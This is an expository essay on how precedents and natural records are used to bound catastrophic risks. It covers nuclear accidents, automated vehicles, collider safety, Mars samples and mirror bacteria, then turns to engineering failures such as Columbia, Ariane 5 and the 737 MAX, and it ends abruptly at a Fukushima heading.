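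The toxicologist knows which chemicals the comparison excludes before assessing any particular one, and so can't decide afterwards that an inconvenient chemical is close enough. An analyst who chooses a reference accident after finding a hazard has much more freedom to judge what is close enough. But the exclusions cover only known dangers, so a chemical that does harm in a new way would pass if its structure looked ordinary.

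### Dragon kings

A low percentile is useful only if the worst members of a class are extreme versions of the others. *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (Sornette, 2009) argued that in many systems the most extreme events come from a different mechanism than the smaller ones, often when the system passes a tipping point, and called these events "dragon kings". *Dragon-kings* (2012) explains that "king" refers to royal families, who are far wealthier than the distribution of wealth among their subjects would predict. If the largest accidents are dragon kings, a long record of small ones may give no warning of them.

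Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, looked for events too large to fit the pattern of the rest among 174 nuclear accidents and incidents. Some had a score on a scale of radiation release in which each step means ten times as much radiation. Fifteen scored above 3.5. Eleven of those scored below 5 and fitted a smooth curve, while the other four (Kyshtym, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) scored between 7 and 8. A model with a separate group for the largest events fitted significantly better than a single curve (p = 0.04). Wheatley and colleagues suggested that accidents above a certain level run out of control.

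Four events are a small basis for a theory, and the analysts chose the form of the second group after seeing the cluster, so the evidence is probably weaker than the p-value implies. The four also have less in common than the theory needs, since Kyshtym was an explosion in a waste tank at a Soviet weapons site and the others were reactor accidents. The evidence for a separate group was weaker for financial damage, with p-values around 0.1. Outside nuclear power, the evidence is also mixed. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) notes that researchers still disagreed about whether earthquakes include dragon kings.

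Other objections apply to any statistics of this kind. Wheatley and colleagues report that some nuclear experts see no stable risk to measure, because every reactor is different and the industry changes its plants after each accident. After Three Mile Island, for example, plants got full control-room simulators and new emergency instructions. Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers' customers also learn from accidents, yet insurers still find regularities they can price. They did find, however, that accidents had become less frequent. Rose and Sweeting, in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, also question whether accidents at one site are independent and whether the known accidents form a random sample.

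The costs give a reason for caution even if dragon kings don't exist. For accidents after 1980, the probability that the cost exceeds $x$ was close to

$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{u}{x}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.55$$

where $u$ is the smallest cost in the sample. An accident costing at least ten times as much as another is still about 28% as likely, because $10^{-0.55} \approx 0.28$. Under a curve like this, the largest accident so far is a poor guide to the largest possible one. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017), in the published version of the study, found that Chernobyl and Fukushima together had cost nearly five times as much as the 173 other events combined.

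After Three Mile Island, the median cost of a nuclear accident fell by a factor of about 3.5, but the most extreme costs became more likely. Better safety measures may have suppressed moderate accidents without preventing the largest, or owners may simply have started to report more small events. If the safety measures explain the change, a plant's improving record of minor accidents would be little evidence that a major one is unlikely.

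The forecasts are less reliable than the shape of the curve. The 2015 version put the chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima at 50% within 50 years, and the 2017 version changed the period to between 60 and 150 years. Neither could measure the effect of safety improvements made after Fukushima. Sornette and Ayoub (2022), in *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks*, used a much larger set of near misses and again found a separate regime for the largest events. They attributed 95% of the risk to external factors and calculated that designs addressing these factors could reduce accidents on the scale of Fukushima to about one every 300 years across the world's reactors.

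### Are automated vehicles safer than human drivers?

Carmakers often compare the total harm from an automated vehicle with the harm from human drivers. In 2017 an ethics commission set up by the German government concluded that licensing automated systems could be justified only if they promised less harm than human driving, which it called "a positive balance of risks". BMW made this positive risk balance the aim of its framework.

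The argument for comparing total deaths is that if automated cars kill fewer people, delaying their deployment means more deaths. Some researchers have argued that even a 10% improvement would justify deployment. A single total also prevents a developer from judging its cars only on the kind of crash in which they do well.

*Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) argues that a positive risk balance is necessary but not sufficient, partly because the result depends on the baseline. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on the safest. An automated car that kept to the safest roads but only matched the average death rate for all roads would therefore be more dangerous than the human drivers it replaced. The age of the car matters too. If a new vehicle has automatic emergency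 braking and most older ones don't, the braking can account for the whole improvement even if the computer driver makes the car less safe.

A total also does not show who gets hurt. Koopman and Widen quote a researcher's example of an automated vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. This would save 900 lives overall but put pedestrians at greater risk. A 2020 European Commission report on the ethics of automated vehicles recommended that no category of road user face a higher risk than before, even if the total falls.

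New types of crash are harder to allow for. Deaths are rare, so developers try to predict them from minor crashes, which accumulate much sooner. But the usual ratio of minor to fatal crashes comes from human drivers and may not hold for computer drivers. A computer driver that brakes for no visible reason may be hit from behind unusually often, and one that misjudges an emergency scene may have few crashes but serious ones. Cars with the same software can also fail together, after a faulty update or when a power cut disables the traffic signals, so the miles they drive aren't the independent trials that the rule of three requires.

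These are good reasons to look at more than the total, but not to ignore it. Refusing to deploy the vehicle in the pedestrian example would mean 900 more deaths, which is hard to defend if the developer could deploy it and then reduce the danger to pedestrians. Regulators would still need to know how the vehicle changes who dies, which can't be learned from the total. If pedestrians account for a fifth of road deaths, a developer who wanted 95% confidence about pedestrians alone would need about five times the 275 million miles, or nearly 1.4 billion miles without a pedestrian death. Until then, regulators would have to judge the risk to pedestrians mostly from less serious crashes and from tests of how well the cars detect them.

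## Natural precedents as a bound

Some hazards have no operating record because nobody has yet built whatever would cause them. Analysts can sometimes use the record of natural events instead. If the same process has occurred naturally many times without disaster, a few more occurrences should be safe. Physicists have worked this argument out most fully for particle colliders, though their first version had a gap.

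### Cosmic rays and the Moon

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York state was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together at record energies. Some people feared that it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, 2000) listed four conditions that would all have to hold for a strangelet to be dangerous: strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last long enough to matter, the collider would have to be able to make one, and it would have to carry a negative charge. The charge matters because a negative strangelet would attract a nucleus, absorb it and perhaps go on to the next, while a positive one would gather electrons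 and form something like an atom. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) estimated that an Earth consumed in this way would end up as a ball about 100 metres in radius.

Cosmic rays, the fast particles and nuclei that arrive from space, have been producing similar collisions for billions of years. Jaffe and colleagues looked at the Moon, which has iron in its surface and no atmosphere to shield it. They calculated that iron nuclei from space had struck iron on the Moon about 10^28 times, at energies at least equal to those of an older Brookhaven accelerator. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10^11 gold collisions in ten years. Since the Moon is still there, the chance of a dangerous strangelet per collision should be below about 10^-28, and the chance over RHIC's lifetime below

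$$2\times10^{11} \times 10^{-28} = 2\times10^{-17}$$

The rule of three would make this figure three times larger, which hardly matters here. The comparison itself is the problem.

### Fast strangelets and slow ones

In a collider, two beams of equal energy meet head-on, so some of what they create may be almost at rest. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, the products keep moving at nearly the speed of light. Dar and colleagues pointed out that a strangelet would probably be about as fragile as a nucleus. Below roughly a tenth of the speed of light, it would have a fair chance of surviving a collision with another nucleus, but a much faster one would almost certainly break up in the lunar soil before it could stop and start to grow. RHIC might therefore be the first machine to make slow strangelets, and the Moon's survival would not be evidence that slow ones are safe.

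The original comparison considered the number and energy of collisions but not the speed of their products. Jaffe and colleagues tried to allow for that speed. They thought most strangelets would emerge with the fragments of the colliding nuclei, not at rest between them, and they assumed that one made on the Moon was a million times less likely to survive stopping than one made at RHIC. They then tried four choices of which lunar collisions to count.

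| Collisions counted on the Moon | Number | Equivalent number after allowing for break-up | Upper bound on the chance of disaster over RHIC's life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, older accelerator's energy | 10^28 | 10^22 | 2 × 10^-11 |
| Iron on iron, RHIC's energy | 2 × 10^22 | 2 × 10^16 | 10^-5 |
| Gold-like nuclei on iron, older accelerator's energy | 10^23 | 10^17 | 2 × 10^-6 |
| Gold-like nuclei on iron, RHIC's energy | 2 × 10^17 | 2 × 10^11 | 1 |

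The bound weakens as the lunar collisions it relies on become more like RHIC's. The last row gives no constraint, since a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. Jaffe and colleagues took the first row most seriously because they had good reasons to think that lower energies favour strangelets and that iron is nearly as good as gold for making them. But those reasons come from theory, so the bound rests only partly on natural evidence. Even the first row's bound would fail if strangelets emerged only at rest between the colliding nuclei, a possibility they considered bizarre.

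### Looking for a better precedent

Dar and colleagues accepted that assumption and looked for a place where nature makes slow strangelets. Occasionally two cosmic rays of nearly equal energy collide head-on in space, as two beams do in a collider. Such collisions are very rare, but the gas that forms a star comes from a volume of about 10^57 cubic centimetres and would collect any strangelets made there over billions of years.

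Let $p$ be the chance that one RHIC collision makes a slow, dangerous strangelet. By their estimate, a typical star would then contain about $10^{16}p$ of them. A galaxy has some 2.5 × 10^10 stars, and the strangelets would have accumulated over 10^10 years, so the galaxy would lose about

$$\frac{2.5\times10^{10} \times 10^{16}p}{10^{10}} = 2.5\times10^{16}\,p$$

stars a year. Each would probably die in something like a supernova. Astronomers see at most about five supernovae per thousand years in such a galaxy, and Dar and colleagues argued that strangelets could not have added more than half as many again without anyone noticing. That limits $p$ to about 10^-19, or 2 × 10^-8 over RHIC's ten years.

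This dealt with the difference in speed, but Jaffe and colleagues described a strangelet it does not cover, one that lasts longer than a ten-millionth of a second but much less than the millions of years a star takes to form. If made at RHIC, it would have time to stop in the surrounding material and begin growing, but if made in space, it would decay before it reached a star. The lunar argument still holds for such short-lived strangelets, but it fails for slow ones. Jaffe and colleagues called the scenario highly contrived but conceded that observation alone could not give a fully satisfactory limit, and their confidence rested on theory. One deliberately generous estimate put the probability that RHIC would make a negative strangelet of plausible size at about 2 × 10^-35, but Ord and colleagues showed that such a figure is only as reliable as the reasoning behind it.

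Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, found further ways the bounds could fail, though he accepted that these did not affect the theoretical case. He also objected to the claim by Dar and colleagues that RHIC would be safe to run for 500 million years, because their bound was consistent with a high probability of destroying the Earth at some point in that time. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, calculated that, with six billion people alive, a risk of 2 × 10^-8 allows for 120 expected deaths and a risk of 10^-5 for 60,000. The first draft of the Brookhaven review had called some of its weaker bounds comfortable, and the reviewers withdrew that description after he complained. These risks are upper bounds rather than estimates, so they don't imply that RHIC was expected to kill 120 people. But a laboratory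 that relies on the bound alone has shown only that the expected number of deaths is no higher.

### Black holes and white dwarfs

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which the laboratory CERN started near Geneva in 2008, prompted a similar fear about microscopic black holes. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) traces how the reassurances changed. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, theorists showed that the LHC might make one under certain assumptions. In 2003 a CERN group replied that any such black hole would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, an effect that most physicists believe in but nobody has observed. A prominent physicist questioned the theory the next year, and CERN commissioned more work.

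Johnson suspects that the reviewers were working towards a fixed answer. He quotes John Ellis, a CERN theorist who worked on the safety assessment, calling such reviews a "foregone conclusion". That is a good reason to check the final argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. The 2008 version was also much better than the earlier ones.

In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) estimated that cosmic rays have already caused as many collisions as about 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth, and about 10^31 in the visible Universe. They acknowledged that the difference in speed mattered here too, and relied on a detailed study by Giddings and Mangano (2008), *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, which assumed for the sake of argument that Hawking radiation doesn't happen and that the black holes last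 for ever.

An electrically charged black hole would lose energy as it passed through matter. The Earth would stop the lighter ones that cosmic rays make, and the Sun would stop the rest. Both have survived for billions of years, so the simple argument works for charged black holes. A neutral one would interact only through gravity. If a cosmic ray made it, it would fly through the Earth and the Sun, whereas the LHC might make one slow enough for the Earth to capture.

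Giddings and Mangano therefore needed something that could stop a neutral black hole, and chose white dwarfs, burnt-out stars that pack roughly the mass of the Sun into a body the size of the Earth. Their argument has three steps:

1. **Stopping.** Black holes are possible at the LHC only if space has extra dimensions, and the number of dimensions affects how easily matter stops them. With six dimensions in total (counting time), the heaviest that the LHC could make would have to cross 6.5 × 10^15 grams of matter per square centimetre. A white dwarf as heavy as the Sun provides twice that.
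2. **Production.** Even if all high-energy cosmic rays were iron nuclei, the least favourable case, a suitable white dwarf would trap more than 5,000 black holes in ten million years.
3. **Growth.** A trapped black hole would destroy the star within 80 million years at most, and usually much sooner.

Strong magnetic fields reduce the energy of cosmic rays before they reach a star's surface, so the argument also depended on white dwarfs with weak fields. Giddings and Mangano listed eight that were heavy enough and at least about 100 million years old. One was around 2.5 billion years old, although another measurement gave a lower mass for it.

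Giddings and Mangano estimate that a black hole would take about 19,000 times as long to grow in the Earth as in a white dwarf. If it can't destroy such a star in 100 million years, it would need nearly two trillion years to destroy the Earth, and the Sun has only about five billion left. This comparison gives a much stronger bound than the one with the Moon, because the star is the harsher test at each step. They also assumed the fastest plausible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the star, so errors in those assumptions should make the real margin larger.

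With eight or more dimensions, some black holes would pass through even a white dwarf, but they would grow so slowly that the Earth would last about 100 billion years. Neutron stars, which are far denser, provide a second check. Their magnetic fields keep out most of the cosmic rays that matter, so Giddings and Mangano considered neutron stars that orbit another star. Cosmic rays hitting the companion would make neutral black holes, and some of these would fly into the neutron star regardless of its field. This check is weaker if the most energetic cosmic rays are mostly heavy nuclei, which nobody had settled by 2008.

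The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga argued that the danger still couldn't be ruled out, and Johnson reports that Giddings and Mangano answered only some of his points. The bound must also be recalculated for each more powerful machine. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) did this in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider* for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy, and excluded stable charged black holes.

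The natural record was less useful for bounding strangelet risk at the LHC than at RHIC. Dar and colleagues had warned that their safety margin would shrink by a factor of about 53,000 at the LHC's energy, which raises the ten-year bound to roughly one in 1,000. Ellis and colleagues mainly used measurements from RHIC, which had by then run for years, as their reference for the LHC. They compared making a strangelet in RHIC's collisions, which behaved like a furnace at 1.6 trillion degrees, to making an ice cube in a furnace. The LHC's collisions would be at least as hot and have fewer of the necessary ingredients in one place.

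### The survivors' point of view

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, argue that the Earth's long history gives a false sense of security, because anyone who asks whether the Earth has survived is certain to find that it has. Even if cosmic disasters sterilised a typical region every 10,000 years, observers would exist only in regions that had so far escaped by luck, and they would see a long, quiet past. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) extends the argument to the record of catastrophes in the history of life, which it describes as heavily skewed for the same reason.

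One solution is to look at things whose destruction we would have survived. Tegmark and Bostrom used the other planets of the solar system, planets around other stars, and stars more than ten billion years old. White dwarfs and distant supernovae also qualify. The Moon probably doesn't, because its conversion into strange matter might have released enough energy to kill everyone on Earth.

Counting past collisions that did no harm doesn't bound the risk of vacuum decay, the possibility that empty space is unstable and that a violent collision could tip it into a lower-energy state. The change would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it happen elsewhere and survive. Jaffe and colleagues had counted about 10^47 relevant cosmic-ray collisions in the region that could have affected us, but we could not have observed any result other than our own survival.

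Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's age instead. If vacuum decay were frequent, few regions would last long, and most observers would find themselves on planets that had formed early. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is fairly late. Using estimates of when habitable planets formed, they concluded with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes happen less often than about once in a billion years at any given place. They assumed that natural collisions are at least 1,000 times as likely as accelerators to cause such a catastrophe, which puts the risk from accelerators below 10^-12 a year.

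In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, Kent (2005) found an error in the original version of the paper. If something destroys planets at a constant rate, but only after they have formed, early and late planets have the same chance of lasting long enough to produce observers, so the Earth's formation date can't be used to infer the rate. The original argument works only for catastrophes that would also have ruined the region before the planet existed, which includes vacuum decay but not strangelets or asteroids. The revised paper acknowledges Kent and uses the Earth's age only where other planets and stars can't provide a bound. Kent also disputed the factor of 1,000, because the most cautious assumptions in the Brookhaven review supported a factor of only ten. Using ten would raise the bound for accelerators to 10^-10 a year.

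Tegmark and Bostrom said that their result covers only disasters that nature could also cause. It gives no bound on nuclear war or engineered microbes.

### Rocks from Mars

Asteroid impacts blast rock off Mars, and some of it lands on Earth as meteorites, usually after millions of years in space. If Mars has microbes that could harm life on Earth, they have presumably had many chances to do so, and a sample brought back by spacecraft might seem to add no new risk.

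The US National Research Council considered and rejected this argument in its 2009 report *Assessment of Planetary Protection Requirements for Mars Sample Return Missions*. It agreed that Martian meteorites had caused no apparent harm in modern times. But nobody can tell whether they have ever delivered anything alive, or whether an arrival in the distant past did damage that left no clear trace. The council judged the risk of large-scale harm to be low but not demonstrably zero, and recommended treating samples as hazardous until tests showed otherwise.

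This argument has much the same weakness as the first collider argument, because even the same microbe would travel under different conditions in a meteorite than in a sealed sample tube. In a meteorite it has to survive the shock of launch, a long exposure to cold and radiation, and the fall through the atmosphere. The tube would protect it from most of that. Impacts also tend to launch hard rock, while a mission would look for sediments that might preserve signs of life. The meteorites are therefore reasonable evidence about tough organisms in hard rock, but poor evidence about delicate organisms in sediment.

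In 2012 the European Science Foundation recommended keeping the chance of releasing one unsterilised Martian particle of 10 nanometres or more below one in a million. It chose that size to cover virus-like particles that carry genes between microbes, as well as whole cells. So strict a limit would have little point if Martian meteorites had already shown that such particles are harmless.

### Mirror-image bacteria

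Many of the molecules of life could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, but living things build their proteins and DNA from only one form of each. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would have all of these molecules reversed. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues (2024) warned against making one, and two of them later wrote in Think Global Health that doing so could become possible within 10 to 30 years.

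The obvious precedent for mirror bacteria is ordinary bacteria. People encounter vast numbers of them every day and seldom fall ill, which offers some reassurance about a familiar bacterium with a few altered genes. But ordinary bacteria are mostly harmless partly because immune systems recognise them, and much of that recognition depends on the shape of their molecules. The two authors wrote that mirror bacteria could resist many of the mechanisms of human immunity. The availability condition may therefore fail for several safeguards at once, so the record of ordinary infections can't set an upper limit on the harm from mirror bacteria.

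There is no known case of a mirror bacterium meeting an animal or a plant, whereas cosmic rays have had 10^28 relevant collisions with the Moon. With no known trials, the rule of three gives no bound. The absence of mirror bacteria in nature isn't evidence that they would fail, because ordinary bacteria could hardly evolve into them one reversed molecule at a time.

The mismatch might also protect us, because a mirror bacterium couldn't use many ordinary nutrients and might grow poorly or not at all outside a laboratory. Ordinary microbes can't show which effect would be stronger, and building a mirror bacterium to find out would create the hazard in question. Johnson describes the same problem at the LHC, where a full risk assessment might need knowledge that only the experiment could provide, although physicists there could at least use evidence from white dwarfs.

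Katarzyna Adamala, the first author of the 2024 warning, had herself worked towards making mirror cells. She told Scientific American, in *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, that she could list the remaining steps and that none depended on a breakthrough that might never come. According to a JCVI press release, *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from “mirror bacteria”* (2024), the ability to make mirror bacteria was at least a decade away. The researchers asked scientists and governments to use that time to study the risks and agree on how to limit them.

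## Accidents in which the comparison failed

No disaster has contradicted the comparisons with cosmic rays, but engineers' comparisons have sometimes failed. Official investigators then read through years of paperwork to find out what people had believed and why. Their reports on five accidents are detailed enough to show which condition for a valid comparison failed and whether anyone could have noticed in time.

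### Columbia and the foam that kept coming off

The space shuttle took off attached to a large fuel tank covered in insulating foam, and pieces of the foam often broke away. On January 16, 2003, 82 seconds after launch, a large piece hit the left wing of the shuttle Columbia and made a hole in it. The piece came from the bipod ramp, a wedge of foam where a strut joined the tank to the shuttle. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on February 1, hot gas entered the wing through the hole and the shuttle broke up, killing its crew of seven.

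The shuttle's designers thought foam could cause damage. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) quotes their specification, which allowed practically no debris from the critical part of the tank. The heat shield only had to withstand impacts of up to 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a paper clip dropped from waist height. But foam came off from the start. After Columbia's first flight in 1981, technicians replaced more than 300 heat-shield tiles, and over the whole programme shuttles returned with an average of 143 dents.

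The foam looked less dangerous with each safe landing, and managers came to see the damage as a maintenance problem. NASA called a problem "in family" if people had experienced it before, analysed it and understood it. Such a problem would lie within the analysed range, but the foam met only the first condition. The Board found that NASA still didn't know why foam came off, and put this down to a lack of thorough hazard analysis. The definition also let the programme approve performance outside the limits as "in family" if it had happened before.

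Even the experience was thin. Most of the dents were small, and they were poor evidence about large pieces from the bipod ramp. The Board confirmed seven losses from the left ramp, including the fatal one, on the 72 flights with good enough pictures. NASA had noticed only four of the six earlier losses. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, four harmless losses put the 95% upper bound on the chance of disaster per loss at

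$$1 - 0.05^{1/4} \approx 0.53$$

With all six it would have been 39%. The record was therefore compatible with a disaster every second or third time.

The last of those six losses happened in October 2002, two missions before Columbia's. A piece about 12 inches long hit one of the booster rockets and left a dent three inches deep. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the loss as an anomaly, which would have required NASA to resolve it or show it was harmless before the next launch. Managers had classified every earlier bipod loss they knew of as an anomaly, but this time they refused. They asked the tank's engineers to find the cause, and the deadline slipped until after Columbia's planned return.

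Parker, Chao and colleagues (2003) assessed the foam damage to Columbia for Boeing, a NASA contractor, while the shuttle was in orbit. Their report, *Orbiter Assessment of STS-107 ET Bipod Insulation Ramp Impact*, used Crater, NASA's official tool for the purpose, which was a formula fitted to impact test results. One slide, *Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration*, compared Crater with tests that used foam pieces of about 3 cubic inches. Boeing estimated the piece that hit Columbia at 1,920 cubic inches, about 640 times as large.

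The engineers trusted Crater because it had predicted more damage than the tests produced. They treated its predictions as an upper bound, which is reasonable as long as the model keeps overestimating damage. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, who had led a 1990 study of the risks from damaged tiles, said in the Los Angeles Times article *Boeing Discounted Analysis of Shuttle Damage* that Boeing had drawn this conclusion from very few samples. The slide itself gave a reason for doubt, because foam needed a lot of energy to break a tile's hard coating but could do significant damage once through. Small differences in energy mattered above that threshold, so tests below it don't show what happens above it.

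The foam also hit the front edge of the wing, which was made of reinforced carbon panels that Crater's tile tests didn't cover. Parker and colleagues noted that no test data existed for foam hitting these panels. The engineers relied instead on tests with ice, reasoning that foam is less dense and so should do less harm. This bounding comparison was reasonable, but it holds only for ice of comparable size and speed, and nobody had fired anything like this piece of foam at a panel.

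In July 2003 the investigators shot a 1.67-pound block of foam at 777 feet per second at a panel that had flown on another shuttle, and it made a hole about 16 inches across. The block had about 15,700 foot-pounds of energy, over two million times the design figure. Warwick, who covered the test for FlightGlobal, reported that the result surprised the testers. In an earlier test the corner of a block had hit a different panel and only cracked it, whereas this time the flat side hit. So the damage depended on the foam's orientation as well as its size and speed.

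NASA had some basis for its confidence in the panels, since tests showed they were much tougher than their specification required. But the Board concluded, in findings reprinted by Spaceflight Now, that Crater was inadequate for judging such damage and that the information available during the mission was enough to work out the foam's effect on the panels. The demand condition had failed, and the analysts had written down the two facts that should have stopped the comparison: the size of the test pieces and the missing panel data.

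NASA had made a similar mistake before. Hot gas had been eroding the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, although the design allowed for no erosion. Engineers came to accept it because the rings had always held and tests suggested that a ring could survive deeper erosion than they had yet seen. On January 28, 1986, NASA launched Challenger when it was 15 degrees Fahrenheit colder than at any previous launch. The cold stiffened the rubber, which failed to seal a joint, and seven people died.

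The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) compares the two histories. The sociologist Diane Vaughan largely wrote that chapter, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), and she calls the pattern "the normalization of deviance". Small increases accumulated because engineers compared each flight with the previous ones and no longer with the original requirement.

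### Ariane 5: software that had always worked

On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off its path and broke up at an altitude of about 3,700 metres, according to ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996). Its inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's position and movement, had flown successfully on Ariane 4. The engineers inferred that it would work on the new rocket too and reused much of the software unchanged.

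One part of the software aligned the instruments before launch. It did nothing useful after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds because on Ariane 4 this let controllers quickly resume an interrupted countdown. During that time it converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format into a 16-bit one, which can't hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity about five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number became too large, the conversion failed, and the unit shut itself down.

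A backup unit running the same software had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board (1996) found that the engineers had identified seven variables that might overflow and had protected four. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that the values were physically limited or had a large margin. They were right about Ariane 4, whose trajectory in the first 40 seconds could not produce a value large enough to cause an overflow. The software's many successful flights on Ariane 4 were therefore no evidence of how it would handle such a value.

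The comparison with Ariane 4 failed for Ariane 5 because the new trajectory produced a value too large for a number conversion in the reused software, and the same fault could disable both the main and backup inertial reference units. The inquiry board criticised the programme's habit of preparing only for random hardware faults, which an identical backup guards against well.

The Ariane 5 accident was probably the easiest of these to prevent, because the rocket's planned trajectory was known beforehand. BTW Media, summarising the inquiry, reports that the specification for the inertial system omitted the trajectory data, and that the full-system tests used simulated outputs instead of the real units. The Board's remedies, listed in ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, included switching off the alignment function after lift-off and testing the complete system with realistic data,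 either of which would have saved the rocket.

### The Boeing 737 MAX: a new fault treated as an old one

The Boeing 737 MAX is an update of an airliner that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified in 1967. Its larger engines tended to push the nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle, known as a high angle of attack. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on two flights, which crashed, killing 189 and 157 people.

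According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS acted when it shouldn't. Boeing treated such a failure as a form of runaway stabiliser, a known fault in which the stabiliser keeps moving by itself. Pilots memorise a procedure for this fault. Boeing assumed that they would recognise the movement, correct it at once with the trim switches on the control wheel, and follow the procedure if the movement continued. On that basis, it rated the failure "major", two steps below "catastrophic".

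The rating affected how much more analysis Boeing had to do. Only the two higher ratings required engineers to trace the effects of each component failure and the combinations of failures that could cause the accident. By accepting the comparison with a runaway stabiliser, Boeing avoided this analysis, which was the work most likely to show that the comparison was wrong. It would have been a good way to notice how much depended on a single sensor.

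To check the rating, Boeing made the stabiliser move in a flight simulator and watched how pilots responded, but it didn't simulate the cause of the movement. In the crashes, the cause was a false angle-of-attack reading, which also set off the stick shaker, a device that rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and brought up warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots had to work out which problem to deal with first. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately allowed for the effect of all these alerts on how pilots would respond.

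The bounding comparison failed its availability condition. The pilot was the main safeguard against a runaway stabiliser, but the sensor fault that set off MCAS also made the pilot less likely to respond as expected, which makes this a common-cause failure.

There was also little evidence that pilots would respond as quickly as assumed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, describes a rule of thumb that allows one second to recognise a fault and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds the stabiliser would move only about 1.1 degrees, which a pilot could easily overcome. The team found no studies to support those times, which came from guidance for test pilots who know what fault to expect. In FAA studies, private pilots sometimes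 took many minutes to recognise and respond to a malfunction.

Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds, where it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and later in development extended it to low speeds with a limit of 2.5 degrees. Boeing regarded high speed as the critical case and did not update the safety analysis. The simulator tests of a false activation went only as far as 0.6 degrees.

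Repetition was another neglected difference. If the pilot used the trim switches and the false reading continued, MCAS started again five seconds later. Boeing judged several activations to be no worse than one, because the pilot would restore the aircraft's balance after each. This holds only if the pilot restores it completely. If the pilot undid only 80% of each 2.5-degree movement, half a degree would remain each time, and after five activations the aircraft would be as far out of balance as after one uncorrected activation. On the first flight to crash, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few.

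Boeing had also analysed a failure that looked worse than a single false sensor reading, in which one sensor gave no reading while the other gave a false one. Because it had already rated this combination catastrophic, Boeing saw no need to redo the analysis after adding MCAS, or to examine a single false reading separately. The supposedly milder failure needed only one fault and led to an accident that the worst case didn't describe. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA stop accepting one "worst-case scenario" as covering all the failures of a system.

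The certification rules made this easier to miss. The manufacturer of an updated aircraft has to reassess the parts that have changed and the parts affected by those changes. The angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the previous model and weren't affected by MCAS, so they fell into neither group, even though they affected MCAS. The review team recommended adding "areas affecting a change" to the rule, which would help with any comparison in which an unchanged part takes on a new role.

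Some of this could have been seen beforehand. Boeing knew the new limit of 2.5 degrees and could have included the other alarms in its simulator. The FAA was less able to see the problem because the description of MCAS was scattered among many documents. The review team believed that if FAA specialists had known the details, they would probably have asked for more analysis, because MCAS used the stabiliser in a new way. Boeing's engineers did not consider MCAS "new or novel", partly because a military tanker already had a version of it.

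The FAA still relied on the comparison after the first crash, telling pilots in November 2018 to respond to a false MCAS activation with the runaway stabiliser procedure. The crew in the second crash apparently cut power to the stabiliser's motor, but only when the aircraft was already badly out of balance, and then seem to have restored it. The safety issues the FAA (2022) lists in its account of Boeing's MCAS redesign include the use of a single sensor, the repeated commands and the amount of stabiliser movement. Pilots do not encounter any of these three when they practise for an ordinary runaway.

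### Fukushima: a wave above the design height

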